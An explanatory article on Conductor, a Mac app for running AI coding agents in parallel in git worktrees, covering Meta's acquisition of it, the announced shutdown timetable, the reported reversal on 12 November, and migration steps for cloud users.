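# Meta's purchase of Conductor and the planned closure of its products

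## What Conductor was and how it ran coding agents side by side

Conductor is a Mac app for running several AI coding agents at once on the same software project. Its maker, a San Francisco startup also called Conductor, announced on 4 November 2026 that it was joining Meta and would close its products in stages, starting with its hosted service, Conductor Cloud. On 12 November its chief executive, Charlie Holtz, reportedly reversed the closure plan. According to *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026), Meta bought the startup for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its AI models and products.

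### Why two agents should not share a folder

A coding agent is an AI program that reads and edits code, runs commands and works through a task with little supervision. The developer types a request, such as "fix the login bug". The agent uses a large language model to choose each step. It searches the project for the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way. A task can take minutes or hours, so a developer waiting for one agent has time to start a second.

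Suppose the second agent works in the same folder as the first. Agent A opens a file and starts drafting a new version. Agent B then changes the same file and saves it. When A saves its version, which it wrote from the older text, it overwrites B's edit. An agent can avoid this by checking for changes before it saves, but A's tests still also run against B's half-finished work, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to A's code. A may even try to repair something that B is still writing. The developer ends up with both tasks' changes mixed together in one folder and has to separate them by hand before anyone can review either.

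Conductor's founders ran into this in June 2025, when they began doing most of their development through Claude Code. In their launch post on the *Conductor* page of Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed them, they recall copying their project into three directories and running Claude in each, which felt "like driving a Subaru with a jet engine strapped on". Separate copies keep the agents apart, but each copy needs its own download and setup, and the developer has to keep track of which agent is doing what in which folder.

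### Workspaces and git worktrees

Most software teams record the history of their code with a program called Git. A git repository holds a project's files and every saved version of them. Each saved version is a commit, and a branch is a named line of commits that developers can extend without changing the main version, then merge back into it. A developer ordinarily has one working folder, which shows one branch at a time. A git worktree is a second working folder attached to the same repository, with its own branch checked out, and is lighter than a second copy of the whole repository.

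A Conductor workspace is a separate copy of a project in which one agent works, along with its chat history. Each workspace is a git worktree, according to the *Git worktrees* page of Conductor's documentation. When a user creates a workspace, Conductor creates a worktree and checks out a branch inside it, and the agent edits files and runs commands there. Conductor can create a worktree quickly, without downloading the project again, because all the worktrees share the same stored history. Git doesn't allow one branch to be checked out in two worktrees at the same time, so separate workspaces normally have separate branches.

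A new worktree contains only the files that git tracks. Developers usually keep passwords and local settings out of git, so a new workspace lacks them, along with any installed dependencies. The user can list files for Conductor to copy, or write a setup script that installs and generates the rest. Two copies of a web application on one Mac cannot both listen on the same network port, so Conductor gives each workspace its own port number, which the user's scripts can use.

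Conductor describes the separation between workspaces as "development isolation, not a security boundary." Agents on the Mac run with the user's permissions, and an agent in one workspace can reach files outside it unless the user sets stricter controls.

### From a task to merged code

The user first adds a repository from a folder on the Mac or from GitHub, the website where many teams keep their shared code. Conductor then creates a workspace named after a city. According to Conductor's *Isolated workspaces*, the app fetches the latest commits from the shared copy of the project before it makes the new branch, so the agent starts from the team's current code even if the developer's own folder is out of date.

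The user then opens a chat in the workspace, picks an agent and describes the work, attaching files, screenshots or logs where they help. A workspace can also start from an existing issue (a bug report or feature request) in GitHub or the project tracker Linear. When the user sends the first message, Conductor instructs the agent to rename the branch to match the work. For most of 2026, users could choose Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or OpenCode. A version of Conductor's *Your first workspace* from after the sale also lists Antigravity and Muse Code, the coding agent Meta launched in August 2026.

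While the agents run, the user can move between workspaces listed in a sidebar to read the chats and see what has changed. In May 2026, Conductor's *Steering* (2026) introduced the ability to redirect an agent in the middle of its work. More than one agent can share a workspace when they need to see the same files, such as when one writes a feature while another reviews it or repairs the tests. Conductor's *Parallel agents* advises separate workspaces for tasks that should land independently.

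The user then reviews the result in a diff, which shows the lines that the agent added and removed. The user can comment on a line and send the comment back to the agent, or restore a file to its earlier state, according to Conductor's *Review and merge a workspace*. A second agent can also inspect the diff, but Conductor's *Workflow* still recommends that the user take a quick look at the running app and read the code. This is sensible because two agents can misunderstand the user's request in the same way.

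If the work is good, the user opens a pull request, a proposal on GitHub to merge the branch into the main version. Colleagues comment on it there, and automatic tests run. One tab in Conductor lists everything left to do before merging: unanswered comments, failed tests and conflicts with the main version (Mogasemi, *The Checks tab*, 2026). After the merge, the user archives the workspace. Since February 2026, Conductor has saved the files as they are at that point, including changes the agent never committed (Conductor, *Better archiving*, 2026), so a user can restore an archived workspace with its chat.

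### Three tasks, three branches and a conflict

For example, a small online shop's checkout code might contain the line `total = price + tax`. The developer wants three things done and creates three workspaces.

| Workspace | Task | Branch | File the agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Accept discount codes | `discount-codes` | `checkout.py` |
| Osaka | Round the tax to whole cents | `round-tax` | `checkout.py` |
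| Quito | Rewrite the help page | `help-page` | `help.html` |

All three agents start from the same commit and work at the same time. The agent in the Lisbon workspace changes the line to `total = price - discount + tax`. The agent in the Osaka workspace changes its own copy to `total = price + round(tax, 2)`. Neither sees the other's edit, and the tests pass in both workspaces.

The developer merges `help-page` first. No other branch changes that file, so git adds the new text. The developer then merges `round-tax`, which also succeeds because the line it changes is still the same in the main version as when the agent in Osaka started.

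The third merge fails. Git compares three versions of the file: the common starting point, the current main version and the version on `discount-codes`. The main version and `discount-codes` have each changed the same line in different ways since the starting point. Git has no rule for choosing between the changes, so it stops and reports a merge conflict. Somebody has to write a line that combines both changes, `total = price - discount + round(tax, 2)`.

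Conductor suggests asking an agent to help resolve such a conflict, then rerunning the tests and rereading the diff. Rereading matters because an agent could clear the conflict by keeping only the discount line. Unless a test covered the rounding fix, it would disappear from the shop without any error message.

Separate worktrees delay conflicts between two agents from the moment of writing, when one edit can silently overwrite another, to the moment of merging, when git has both versions and the developer can choose how to resolve them. Git detects only overlapping text, so if one agent renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name in a different file, the branches merge cleanly and the program breaks. Teaching slides from UT Austin list the belief that separate worktrees eliminate coordination conflicts as a common misunderstanding about parallel agents. Anthropic's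 guidance on running Claude Code sessions in parallel includes whether the workers edit the same files as one of the questions that should decide the set-up. Conductor's method works best when the work can be divided into pieces that barely overlap, and Conductor left that division to the developer.

Conductor built an interface and a workflow around worktrees, a standard feature of git, which is free. Claude Code can also start a session in a worktree with the option `claude --worktree`. Conductor acknowledged this in its documentation and recommended its app to people who also wanted the sidebar, setup scripts, diff view and pull request tools in one place.

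### Local Conductor and Conductor Cloud

Conductor came in two forms. Local Conductor ran agents on the user's own Mac. The agent program, the project files and the commands were all on that computer, but the language model behind each agent ran on its provider's servers. Conductor Cloud, which launched on 30 July 2026 (Conductor, 2026), ran the agents in virtual machines that Conductor operated on infrastructure from the cloud company Vercel. Users reached both kinds of workspace from the same Mac app, and the chat, diff and pull request steps were the same in each.

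| | Local Conductor | Conductor Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Where the files and agents run | The user's Mac | A Linux virtual machine |
| When the laptop shuts | The agents stop | The agents carry on until the machine goes to sleep |
| Where the chats are | On the Mac | On Conductor's servers |
| Who can open a workspace | The user | Anyone in the user's organisation |
| Where the shared code can live | GitHub or another git host | GitHub only |

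The second row shows the main reason for having a cloud service. An agent that needs three hours for a task is awkward to run on a laptop that its owner wants to take home. In May 2026 Conductor had tried a partial remedy, an experimental setting that kept the Mac awake while an agent was working and switched itself off below 10% battery. The cloud service instead ran agents on virtual machines, each with eight virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 32 GB of temporary storage, according to Conductor's *Cloud FAQ*.

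The cloud also made Conductor a product for teams. An organisation set up one shared template with its repositories, passwords and installed software, and every new cloud workspace began as a copy of it. According to Conductor, a colleague could open the same workspace, follow the conversation with the agent and continue it. Conductor's *Work with cloud workspaces* explains how developers who preferred other tools could connect an editor on the Mac to the virtual machine, or mirror the machine's files to a local folder.

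Conductor Cloud was less private than local Conductor because the company had to store conversations in order to show them to a whole team. In local Conductor, the user's messages went straight to the model provider, and the session stayed on the Mac. Conductor's privacy notice of June 2026 said that the local app might also send the first message of a chat to an outside AI provider to generate a title, without storing it, and that users could turn this off. Closing the cloud service therefore threatened users' data directly, while people who worked only on their Macs already had their code and chats there.

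An iPhone app followed the cloud launch. According to the entry *Conductor* in the software directory EveryDev, users could start and steer cloud agents from the phone, review their work, track the status of a pull request and merge the changes. The agents stayed in the virtual machines. The app could also control local workspaces through a feature called Remote Control, but the Mac had to stay on because shutting it down ended the local session.

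### Who paid for what

Conductor's users paid Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers directly for AI models, rather than through Conductor, even when they used cloud workspaces. They connected the subscriptions they already had for Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, or entered an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, with each use billed to the key's owner. Running agents in parallel raised these costs. Anthropic warns that running several sessions at once multiplies the use of tokens, the units of text by which providers measure usage.

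The local app was free and let users run as many agents in parallel as they wanted. Conductor's *Pricing* page listed three paid plans above the free one.

| Plan | Price | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $50 a month | Cloud workspaces, the iPhone app, live collaboration among up to five Pro users, and an interface through which other programs could start and direct agents |
| Teams | $60 per user a month | Collaboration for teams of any size, central billing, an administrator's portal |
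| Enterprise | By negotiation | Company-wide sign-in, further security and privacy controls, dedicated support |

Teams was open by invitation only. Conductor did not charge separately for computing time in the cloud, though it planned to. A developer with one Mac and a Claude subscription could use the original product indefinitely without paying Conductor anything. Conductor's income therefore depended heavily on a cloud service it had launched about fourteen weeks before announcing the sale, and on customers who wanted to work together or away from their desks.

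### The company before the sale

Charlie Holtz and Jackson de Campos, who met as students at Brown University, founded the company in 2024 and took it through Y Combinator's summer programme that year. Holtz had led growth at Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, and before that wrote software for the investment firm Point72. Their first product was Melty, a code editor with a built-in AI that followed the developer's work from the terminal to GitHub. The company kept the legal name Melty, Inc. after its product changed.

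The founders released Conductor in July 2025, first as a way to run several copies of Claude Code. On 30 March 2026 Conductor (2026) announced a $22 million Series A, usually a startup's first large round of investment, from the venture capital firms Spark and Matrix. Matrix had also led its seed round, and Conductor said it had raised $24 million in total. In the March announcement, the company also said its user base had grown tenfold since January and named companies where dozens of engineers used the app, including Google, Amazon, Spotify and Meta itself. On 2 April Conductor (2026) announced that Guillaume Sabran, who had made cmd, a tool that brought AI into Apple's Xcode programming software, had joined the company. Conductor was still very small in November, when ten people signed the statement about Meta.

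Conductor claims on its pricing page to be trusted by "100k+ builders," without dating or defining the figure. The number could include everyone who ever downloaded the free app, so it doesn't show how many people used Conductor in a given week or how many paid for it.

When a large company buys a very small one, the purchase may be an acquihire (from "acquire" and "hire"), made mainly to hire the smaller company's staff. The buyer may then shut the product, leave it running or build parts of it into something else. A quick closure is some evidence of an acquihire, since a buyer who wanted the product or its customers would usually keep them. It is not proof, because buyers also close products to rebuild them under their own name.

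## What Meta bought and why

The news site Axios first reported the sale on Wednesday 4 November 2026. Charlie Holtz confirmed it on X and in a statement on Conductor's site. Meta confirmed it to TechCrunch but declined to comment further and did not disclose the price, according to Dina.

Knowing how Meta divided the price would help more in judging what it valued than knowing the total, because large companies have paid enormous sums both for coding products and for individual engineers. A buyer who mainly wants the staff often pays much of the price in shares that employees receive only if they stay, while a buyer who wants the product tends to pay more of it to the existing owners.

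### Where the team went

Holtz said the team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs and work with Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman. Wang co-founded Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale in June 2025 and made Wang its first chief AI officer. When Meta set up the labs in 2025, The Decoder reported that Friedman, a former GitHub chief executive, would focus on applied research and AI products. Conductor's team makes a tool for developers, so it fits Friedman's product work better than model training.

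Ten people, including both founders, signed Conductor's statement, though not all of them necessarily took jobs at Meta. Ten people would be a tiny addition to a division that had just under 3,000 employees after a round of layoffs, according to News Central TV's *Meta Joins AI Coding Race*.

Meta acquired the product as well as the staff. The announcement page's footer has the name "Conductor from Meta" and a Meta copyright notice. As the owner, Meta could have kept the app open to new customers while moving some of the team to other work, but it chose to wind the app down.

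### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Meta gave TechCrunch no reason for the purchase. Holtz gave a partial one in the statement: "We have some big, crazy plans for the next interface." He promised users something new in early 2027. Conductor said it couldn't yet share much about what the team would build.

Dina's account of the deal relies on Holtz, Conductor, Axios and Meta's confirmation, and quotes no unnamed insiders. The other motives in the coverage are journalists' inferences. According to Dina, Axios called developers the most important power users of AI. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (*Meta布局AI代碼 收購Conductor*, 2026) interpreted the deal as an attempt to build a strong developer ecosystem and compete for core users. Sunil (*Meta acquires AI coding startup Conductor*, 2026) described it as part of Meta's wider investment in agents and software development.

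Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta und OpenAI kaufen Coding-Agent-Startups*, gave a more technical reason, that projects often need several agents and developers have had little infrastructure for coordinating them. Cornelißen saw the same need behind OpenAI's agreement, announced that day, to buy Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and managing code. This helps explain why a large AI company would be interested in Conductor, but not why Meta would then plan to close it.

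### Meta's late start in coding tools

Meta had admitted that it was behind its rivals in coding. When it launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, Meta listed "long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows" among its "current performance gaps" in a technical blog post, Fortune reported. A long-horizon agent can keep working through a task with many steps. Conductor made no models, so buying it could not close those gaps directly, but it could give Meta people who knew how developers used other companies' models for such work.

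In July, Deutscher reported in *Meta to release new AI model with advanced coding capabilities ‘soon’* (2026) that another release was near. Meta then released Muse Code in beta on 5 August, as a tool for planning, writing and validating code. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) describes it as Meta's first coding agent. Conductor's founders had moved most of their own development to Claude Code about fourteen months earlier.

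Muse Code is built around a harness, the software that gives a language model access to files, runs the commands it requests and returns the results. By August, Meta had its own model and coding agent. Conductor, which works one level above the harness, would give it an established interface for supervising many agents at once.

SiliconANGLE reported that Meta also made Muse Code and Muse Spark available through its own programming interfaces and through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies. In October, Meta released open weights for Muse Spark, so outsiders could download and run the model, but kept its Muse Wonder models closed. Meta was therefore already trying to reach developers through other companies' software, and Conductor's menu of agents could serve the same purpose.

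Meta also competed on price. *Facebook changed the way we build frontends*, a post on the developer coderbyheart's personal blog, puts Meta's launch price at 25% of what competitors charged. Customers could pay more to prevent Meta from retaining any of their data, which suggests that the data had some value to Meta.

Meta was using its own engineers to improve its coding AI. *Meta turns its engineers into trainers in coding race* (Li, 2026) described an "unusually aggressive internal training campaign" alongside the public launch, meant to close the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI.

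There is no reliable count of how many developers use Muse Code. Cornelißen wrote that it reportedly had more than 10 million users, but Dina gives that figure for the Muse assistant, a different product. Dina's version is more plausible, because 10 million users in three months would be extraordinary for a coding tool launched in beta, and Cornelißen's article also dates Conductor's launch to summer 2026, a year too late.

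Meta's rivals could offer coding agents to their existing customers, though the available figures for those customers do not count programmers either. According to Citizen Digital's *Meta chases OpenAI, Anthropic with new AI coding app*, OpenAI said in February that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, including 50 million paying consumers and 9 million businesses. Anthropic said in March that its paid subscriptions had more than doubled in 2026. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company, had announced that it would buy the coding startup Cursor for $60 billion. Three of the four agents that Conductor offered for most of 2026 (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) belonged, or were due to belong, to Meta's competitors.

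### The team, the interface or the developers

Meta may have wanted Conductor's team, its interface, access to the developers who used it to run rivals' agents, or all three. Each motive would lead Meta to treat the product differently.

| Main motive | What Meta would do with Conductor | What Meta would do about Claude Code and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The team | Close it, or maintain it with as little work as possible | Let support end when the app closes |
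| The interface | Rebuild it as a Meta product, keeping the old app until the new one is ready | Put Muse Code first and treat the others as optional |
| Developers who use rivals' agents | Keep it open and seek more users | Keep both working well, since users came for them |

#### The team

The 4 November plan looks much like an acquihire. Conductor stopped accepting new users that day and said it would refund active subscribers. It limited future work on the local app to new models and critical bug fixes.

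Meta also had a record of paying heavily to recruit people. After Wang arrived, he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered researchers at rival laboratories pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Fortune. This is only limited evidence that Meta bought Conductor for its team, because those offers went to AI researchers, whereas Conductor's team had built an app on top of other companies' agents. If Meta wanted these ten people, it was probably for their knowledge of designing tools for developers.

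Some of the plan fits this explanation less well. Supporting local Conductor into 2027 would take some of the small team's time, and Holtz's reported reversal of the wind-down on 12 November could take more. Meta might accept that to calm annoyed users even if it had little interest in the app. Still, a company that wanted only the staff would have good reason to end the work quickly.

#### The interface

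The only thing Holtz said the team would build is an interface, which favours this explanation. The dates also fit, since Conductor planned to support the local app until early 2027 and hoped to have its replacement ready by then, which would let users move directly from one to the other.

Any competent team could build an app on git worktrees, so Meta did not need to buy Conductor for the underlying technique. It is harder to learn what confuses people about running several agents, when they want to interrupt an agent, and how much they will review before merging. Conductor's team had spent sixteen months learning this from users. The interface was therefore worth much more to Meta with its designers than without them, so the two explanations largely overlap.

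Meta also had an internal use for such an interface. By Conductor's account, dozens of Meta's engineers already used the app, so Meta could judge it from their experience before buying. The coderbyheart post argues that Meta wants its coding model mainly to write its own software more cheaply and quickly, since its main business is advertising. That argument is about the model, but it would apply equally to a better way of supervising agents. In that case Meta could recover the cost of the purchase without selling the new tool. It would also have less reason to keep supporting Claude Code and Codex, unless its own engineers still used them.

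The phrase "next interface" suggests more than the existing app under Meta's name. Holtz may have meant a single place for directing agents on many kinds of work, or just a better Conductor, but his statement is too vague to tell which.

#### Developers who use rivals' agents

Conductor's position between developers and their agents could help Meta win customers. Someone who has used Claude Code in Conductor for months could try Muse Code on the next task without learning a new app and compare the results in the same diff view. If Muse Code completed the task at a quarter of the price, the user might stay with it. The app's owner also decides which agents appear in the menu and which is listed first.

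Muse Code appeared in Conductor's documentation after the sale, but so did Google's Antigravity, so the change could equally reflect Conductor's habit of supporting whichever agents its users wanted. Antigravity's inclusion indicates that Meta had not immediately limited the app to Muse Code.

The main evidence against this motive is the decision to stop new sign-ups and downloads. An app closed to new users can introduce Muse Code only to its existing users. Meta would have gained more by leaving the free app open while its own agent was new and cheap. Dina and 星島日報 are probably right that Meta wants to win over developers, but the original wind-down would have been a poor use of Conductor's existing customers for that purpose.

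Meta might instead have hoped to bring those customers to the new product. Holtz told them, "If you liked Conductor, you're gonna love what's coming", and free pro features gave existing subscribers a reason to stay in the meantime. In that case, Meta was buying the team's reputation among developers, and closing the old app would be acceptable if enough of its users switched.

Meta may also have wanted records of how people work with coding agents, which could help it improve a new agent. Conductor's existing records are an unlikely motive, because the company said it had never sold user data or trained models on it, still would not, and would delete all of it when the app shut down. These promises covered Conductor, however, and Meta could set different terms for the new product.

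Judging by the evidence from 4 November, Meta most likely bought the team to build a new interface and saw access to rivals' customers as a secondary benefit. How the new product treats Claude Code and Codex would be a good test of this. In the statement, Holtz promised "new models" for local Conductor but did not mention either agent or say which agents its successor would run. If the successor runs only Muse Code, Meta will have used the team mainly to strengthen its own agent. Full support for all three agents would suggest that Meta wants developers to work in its app even when they pay Anthropic or OpenAI for the model. Meta could not guarantee that support on its own, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide how outside apps may use their agents.

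## The announced closing dates and the reversal of 12 November

Under the plan of 4 November, Conductor Cloud would have closed sixteen days later and local Conductor months after that, in 2027. The reported reversal came on 12 November, the day before Conductor Cloud was due to become read-only.

### The timetable

Conductor published the dates below Holtz's statement.

| Date | Local Conductor | Conductor Cloud |
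|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2026 | No new sign-ups or downloads. Existing users carry on. | No new customers. Existing Pro users keep their access free of charge. |
| 13 November | No change | Read-only. Users can read old chats and export data but cannot send messages. |
| 20 November | No change | Closes. Conductor begins deleting user data. |
| Until early 2027 | New models and critical bug fixes | Closed |
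| Early 2027 | Starts winding down. Conductor hopes to have something new ready. | Closed |

The announcement, made on a Wednesday, gave cloud users 9 days before they would lose the ability to give their agents work and 16 days before deletion would begin. Conductor asked them to export their data before 20 November. The service was due to become read-only on a Friday, so teams that used cloud agents every day had six full weekdays in between to find another service or move their work back to their own Macs. For the week after that, they would only be able to read and export their data.

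The notice period for local Conductor is harder to work out because the company never named a day. On the announcement page, it said in one answer that the app would "start winding down in early 2027" and in another that it would delete all user data "when the app shuts down in early 2027". It therefore gave "early 2027" for both the start of the wind-down and the shutdown. Counting from 4 November, users had at least 58 days if "early 2027" meant 1 January, and nearly five months if it meant the end of March.

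Conductor also did not say whether copies of the app already installed on Macs would keep opening without updates or stop working. It had a way to retire old copies, because since 30 July it had required users to update once it no longer supported their version. Even a copy that still opened would soon have been out of date, because the app included its own versions of Claude Code and Codex, which Conductor updated in almost every release.

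The timetable omitted two smaller products. The interface that let customers' own programs direct cloud agents would have had no agents left to direct after 20 November. The iPhone app would have lost its cloud workspaces and kept only its remote control of a user's Mac.

### A service still growing when the notice came

Conductor Cloud would have been 113 days old on its announced last day. The October entries in Releasebot's *Conductor Release Notes* (2026), an outside copy of the company's changelog, contain no hint of a closure. On 2 October Conductor released the iPhone app, which at first worked only with cloud workspaces. On 15 October it removed the older beta version of cloud workspaces from personal accounts. On 23 October it made the app start faster for organisations with many workspaces and fixed several faults in the cloud service. The closing notice came twelve days later,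 on 4 November.

The release that included the closing notice also improved archived cloud workspaces, which now showed their pull requests, file tree and last known changes. Conductor may have finished this work before the deal. Customers could not have predicted the closure from the product itself.

Conductor at first kept its promise to local users. Its 4 November release added OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and the next, on 9 November, added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so neither company had blocked Conductor in the first days after its sale to a competitor. OpenAI had more reason than most to reconsider, since it had partnered with Conductor on 29 September on a feature that let users connect their ChatGPT plans in a few clicks.

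The 9 November release also shows that the cloud closure was still going ahead. It fixed a shutdown banner in cloud workspaces whose "Read the announcement" link had opened Conductor's homepage. The cloud was due to go read-only four days later.

### The reversal

On 12 November the site RuntimeWire reported that Holtz had said development of Conductor would continue inside Meta. The report came eight days after the sale became public and eight days before the scheduled deletion of cloud data.

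Conductor (2026) confirmed the reversal in an update to its changelog entry of 4 November: "Conductor isn't shutting down. Conductor is back." The company left the original text above the update, so the entry still lists the closing dates for both products. The update is undated and does not name the cloud service or the local app, but it probably covers both because it appears directly below their closing dates.

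Conductor's removal of the shutdown banner from cloud workspaces in version 0.94.2 supports that reading. The changelog gives no separate date for this version, but Releasebot's copy of the changelog, last updated on 11 November, does not include the version, so Conductor probably released it at about the time of the reversal or soon after. In early December Conductor's website was still running, now under the heading "Building Conductor at Meta" (Conductor, 2026).

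With that heading, the team now presents itself as building Conductor, a change from its farewell of 4 November. It has not explained whether the new product it promised for early 2027 will be a later version of the same app or a separate tool alongside it, or whether it has dropped that product.

Conductor's update gave no reason for the reversal, which limits what can be inferred about Meta's motives. The plan to close the product was the best evidence that Meta had bought Conductor mainly for its staff. After the reversal, the plan is much weaker evidence of what Meta wants now, but it is still good evidence of what the two companies intended when they announced the deal, because they had already set exact dates for closing the cloud.

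Eight months earlier, Meta had similarly reversed a plan to end access to Horizon Worlds, its virtual social world, through virtual reality headsets. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, announced on Instagram that "we will keep Horizon Worlds working in VR for existing games". Dawn's *Meta flip flops on decision to shut down Horizon Worlds in VR* (2026), citing WIRED, dates this to one day after the closing notice, while Gizmodo's *Meta After Killing the Metaverse* dates it to two days after. Bosworth explained that the community was adamant about keeping headset access. But Meta planned no more Horizon games for VR, because it believed creators and users had already moved to phones, and it promised to keep the VR version only "for the foreseeable future". Holtz reportedly went further for Conductor, saying development would continue. Still, the Horizon case is a reason to read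 "isn't shutting down" carefully, because Meta can keep a product open without investing much more in it.

### Where the cloud and the local app stand

Conductor has published no record of whether Conductor Cloud went read-only on 13 November. It probably did not, because Holtz had reportedly announced the day before that work would go on, and the only reason to block new messages was to prepare for a closure. A short interruption is possible if the change was already under way.

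The evidence that Conductor Cloud stayed open after 20 November is better, though still indirect. Conductor took down the warning banner, which it would have had every reason to leave up if it were about to delete its customers' data. It could in theory have removed the banner to tidy up after the service closed, but by then customers would have had no working cloud workspaces in which to see it. Conductor Cloud therefore most likely stayed open, although there is no direct confirmation from Conductor or a customer that agents were still running there after the 20th.

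The company may well have reopened sign-ups, since "Conductor is back" would be an odd way to describe an app that new users could not download. But its update does not mention sign-ups, downloads or upgrades to paid plans, and the company could have kept both products running only for existing users. The update also does not say whether Pro subscribers, who had been using the paid features free since 4 November, would start paying again.

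The early 2027 end date for the local Mac app appears to be void, since it was part of the plan that Conductor cancelled and the company has not announced another. The addition of Antigravity and Muse Code after the sale also suggests that the date no longer applies, because new agents go beyond the "new models and critical bug fixes" that Conductor had promised for the app's last months. However, neither Conductor nor Meta has committed to a minimum period of support, whereas under the original plan users knew that updates would continue until early 2027.

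## What the change meant for developers who used Conductor

From 4 to 12 November, Conductor's users had to plan as if the closing dates were real. Developers who ran agents only on a Mac could wait until the new year, but teams whose own software started agents in Conductor Cloud had nine days to rebuild that software around an alternative.

### What each group stood to lose

Free users of local Conductor had the least to lose. Their code and chats were already on their own Macs, and they would keep getting new models and critical bug fixes. They could no longer upgrade to a paid plan, and colleagues who had never used the app could no longer download it. They did not have to do anything before early 2027.

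When that date came, their main task would have been to save old chats. Conductor's *FAQ* has instructions for moving chats to a new computer, which would also work for a backup. The user quits Conductor and the agents, then copies Conductor's two folders and the folders where Claude Code and Codex keep their files. On a new Mac, the copies have to go in the same places. A careful user would also have restored any archived workspace with uncommitted work, since those files might be hard to recover without the app.

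Some subscribers to the $50 Pro plan also did most of their work on the Mac. Local agents were free and unlimited for everyone, so these subscribers would lose only cloud workspaces, live collaboration and most uses of the iPhone app. Until the closure, they could use the Pro features without paying. They only had to check before 20 November that nothing they needed was still in the cloud.

Conductor promised active subscribers a refund but did not say how much. A subscriber whose month had begun on 1 November would get $50 from a full refund, or $45 from a refund for the 27 days left on 4 November. Users had paid for models through separate Anthropic or OpenAI subscriptions, which would still work outside Conductor.

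People who worked mainly in Conductor Cloud had much more to do. From 13 November they would no longer be able to instruct their agents, so they would have to move any unfinished tasks to a Mac or another service. Conductor did not say whether they could still transfer a workspace to a Mac during the read-only week that began then, so the last safe day for a transfer was 12 November.

Some teams had automated their use of the cloud. On 23 July, Conductor opened early access to its API, the interface for customers' own programs, according to Conductor's *Changelog* (2026). It also offered routines, saved jobs that created cloud workspaces when they ran. Both depended on sending agents new messages, so both would have become useless on 13 November, and Conductor announced no way to move them. Local Conductor was a poor substitute because a release on 2 October had stopped agents in local workspaces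 from trying to create or control other workspaces through Conductor's command-line tool.

GitKraken's *Conductor is joining Meta. What that means if you run parallel agents* (2026) described two weeks to leave the cloud as "pretty tight", especially for people who had built scripts around it. GitKraken makes a competing tool, Kepler, and stood to gain customers if Conductor's users felt they had to hurry. It published the post on 9 November under a banner reading "Your Parallel Agents, After Conductor". The dates still support its complaint, because a script that sent tasks to cloud agents would have failed after nine days, even sooner than the two weeks GitKraken cited.

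### Transfer to local and Export data

Conductor's Mac app gave cloud users two ways to retrieve their work. They could right-click a cloud workspace and choose "Transfer to local" to move it and its chats to the Mac, where they could continue working in it. They could also use "Export data" in the account settings to download an archive of everything Conductor held for them, which was mainly useful as a record.

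In its announcement, Conductor did not list the archive's contents or describe its format. The archive very likely included the chats, which Conductor kept on its own servers. It is much less certain that the archive included files an agent had changed but not committed, because those were on a virtual machine's disk. Conductor also did not say whether a transfer carried uncommitted changes. It would be odd to move a workspace without them, but the sensible precaution was to commit everything and push the commits to GitHub before transferring.

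Shared workspaces raised another problem. Conductor keeps a local workspace only in the app on one person's Mac, so a transfer turned a team's conversation into one member's private copy. Conductor did not say whether one member's archive would include colleagues' messages, so a team that wanted a complete record had good reason to ask everyone to export.

Users could also copy files out directly by connecting an editor or turning on "Sync to a local directory", Conductor's file mirroring feature. This would save uncommitted changes but not necessarily the chats. The copies were worth checking, because it was only in mid-October that Conductor had fixed faults that made file sync download the same files repeatedly and caused large downloads to get stuck.

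### A developer with six cloud workspaces

Suppose a developer at a small company has six cloud workspaces on the morning of 4 November. Two contain finished work, with pull requests open on GitHub. Two are half done, and their agents pushed some commits on Tuesday and have changed eleven more files since. One holds an experiment that the agent committed but never pushed. The last has no code, only a long conversation in which the developer and Claude planned a new payment system.

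The table shows what would have happened under the original plan.

| What the developer has | Where it is | If the developer does nothing | How to save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed branches from four workspaces | GitHub | They survive | Nothing to do |
| Eleven changed files and one unpushed experiment | The virtual machines | They disappear | Commit and push them |
| Six chat histories | Conductor's servers | They disappear | Transfer the workspaces or export the data |
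| Setup scripts | The organisation's settings in Conductor | They disappear, unless the repository has a copy | Copy them into the repository |
| Stored secrets, such as passwords and API keys | The same settings | Conductor's copies disappear, but the keys still work | Find the originals or create new keys |

The code is the easiest part to save. Until 13 November, when the agents stop accepting messages, the developer can tell each of the three agents concerned to commit everything and push the branch, which takes a few minutes. The developer already had good reason to push often, because Conductor's *Cloud Computer* describes each virtual machine's storage as "ephemeral".

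The planning conversation needs more thought because it isn't in git. The developer could transfer the workspace, but then no one else would have the chat. It would be better to also ask Claude to write the plan into a file and push it, so colleagues can read the decisions without the conversation.

Developers could easily forget the two kinds of setup script that Conductor kept in the organisation's settings. An install script added software to the shared template from which new workspaces started, and a setup script ran in each new workspace. Neither used any setup instructions a project already had for local Conductor. Conductor's *Cloud workspace environment variables* recommended committing one script to the repository and having both local and cloud workspaces run it, to avoid keeping two versions. A developer who had followed this advice would lose only the short commands that started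 the script.

Even a saved script may not work on the Mac, because the cloud machines ran Linux. Conductor's example of an install script contains this line:

`sudo dnf install -y postgresql16`

It installs a database with a Linux tool that Macs do not have, so the developer would have to install the database another way before the project's tests could run.

Developers cannot copy their secret keys from the settings page because Conductor hides each value once it is saved. They can still read the keys from a terminal inside their workspaces, but Conductor warns them not to ask an agent to print them into a chat. It is safer to create new keys and cancel the old ones, which also makes any copy left on Conductor's servers useless. If developers then enter the new keys in local Conductor, it saves them on the Mac.

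Finally, the developer would have less computing power. The six cloud workspaces had a total of 48 virtual processors and 96 GB of memory. After the move, their tests, databases and web servers would share one laptop, so the developer would probably have to run fewer tasks at once.

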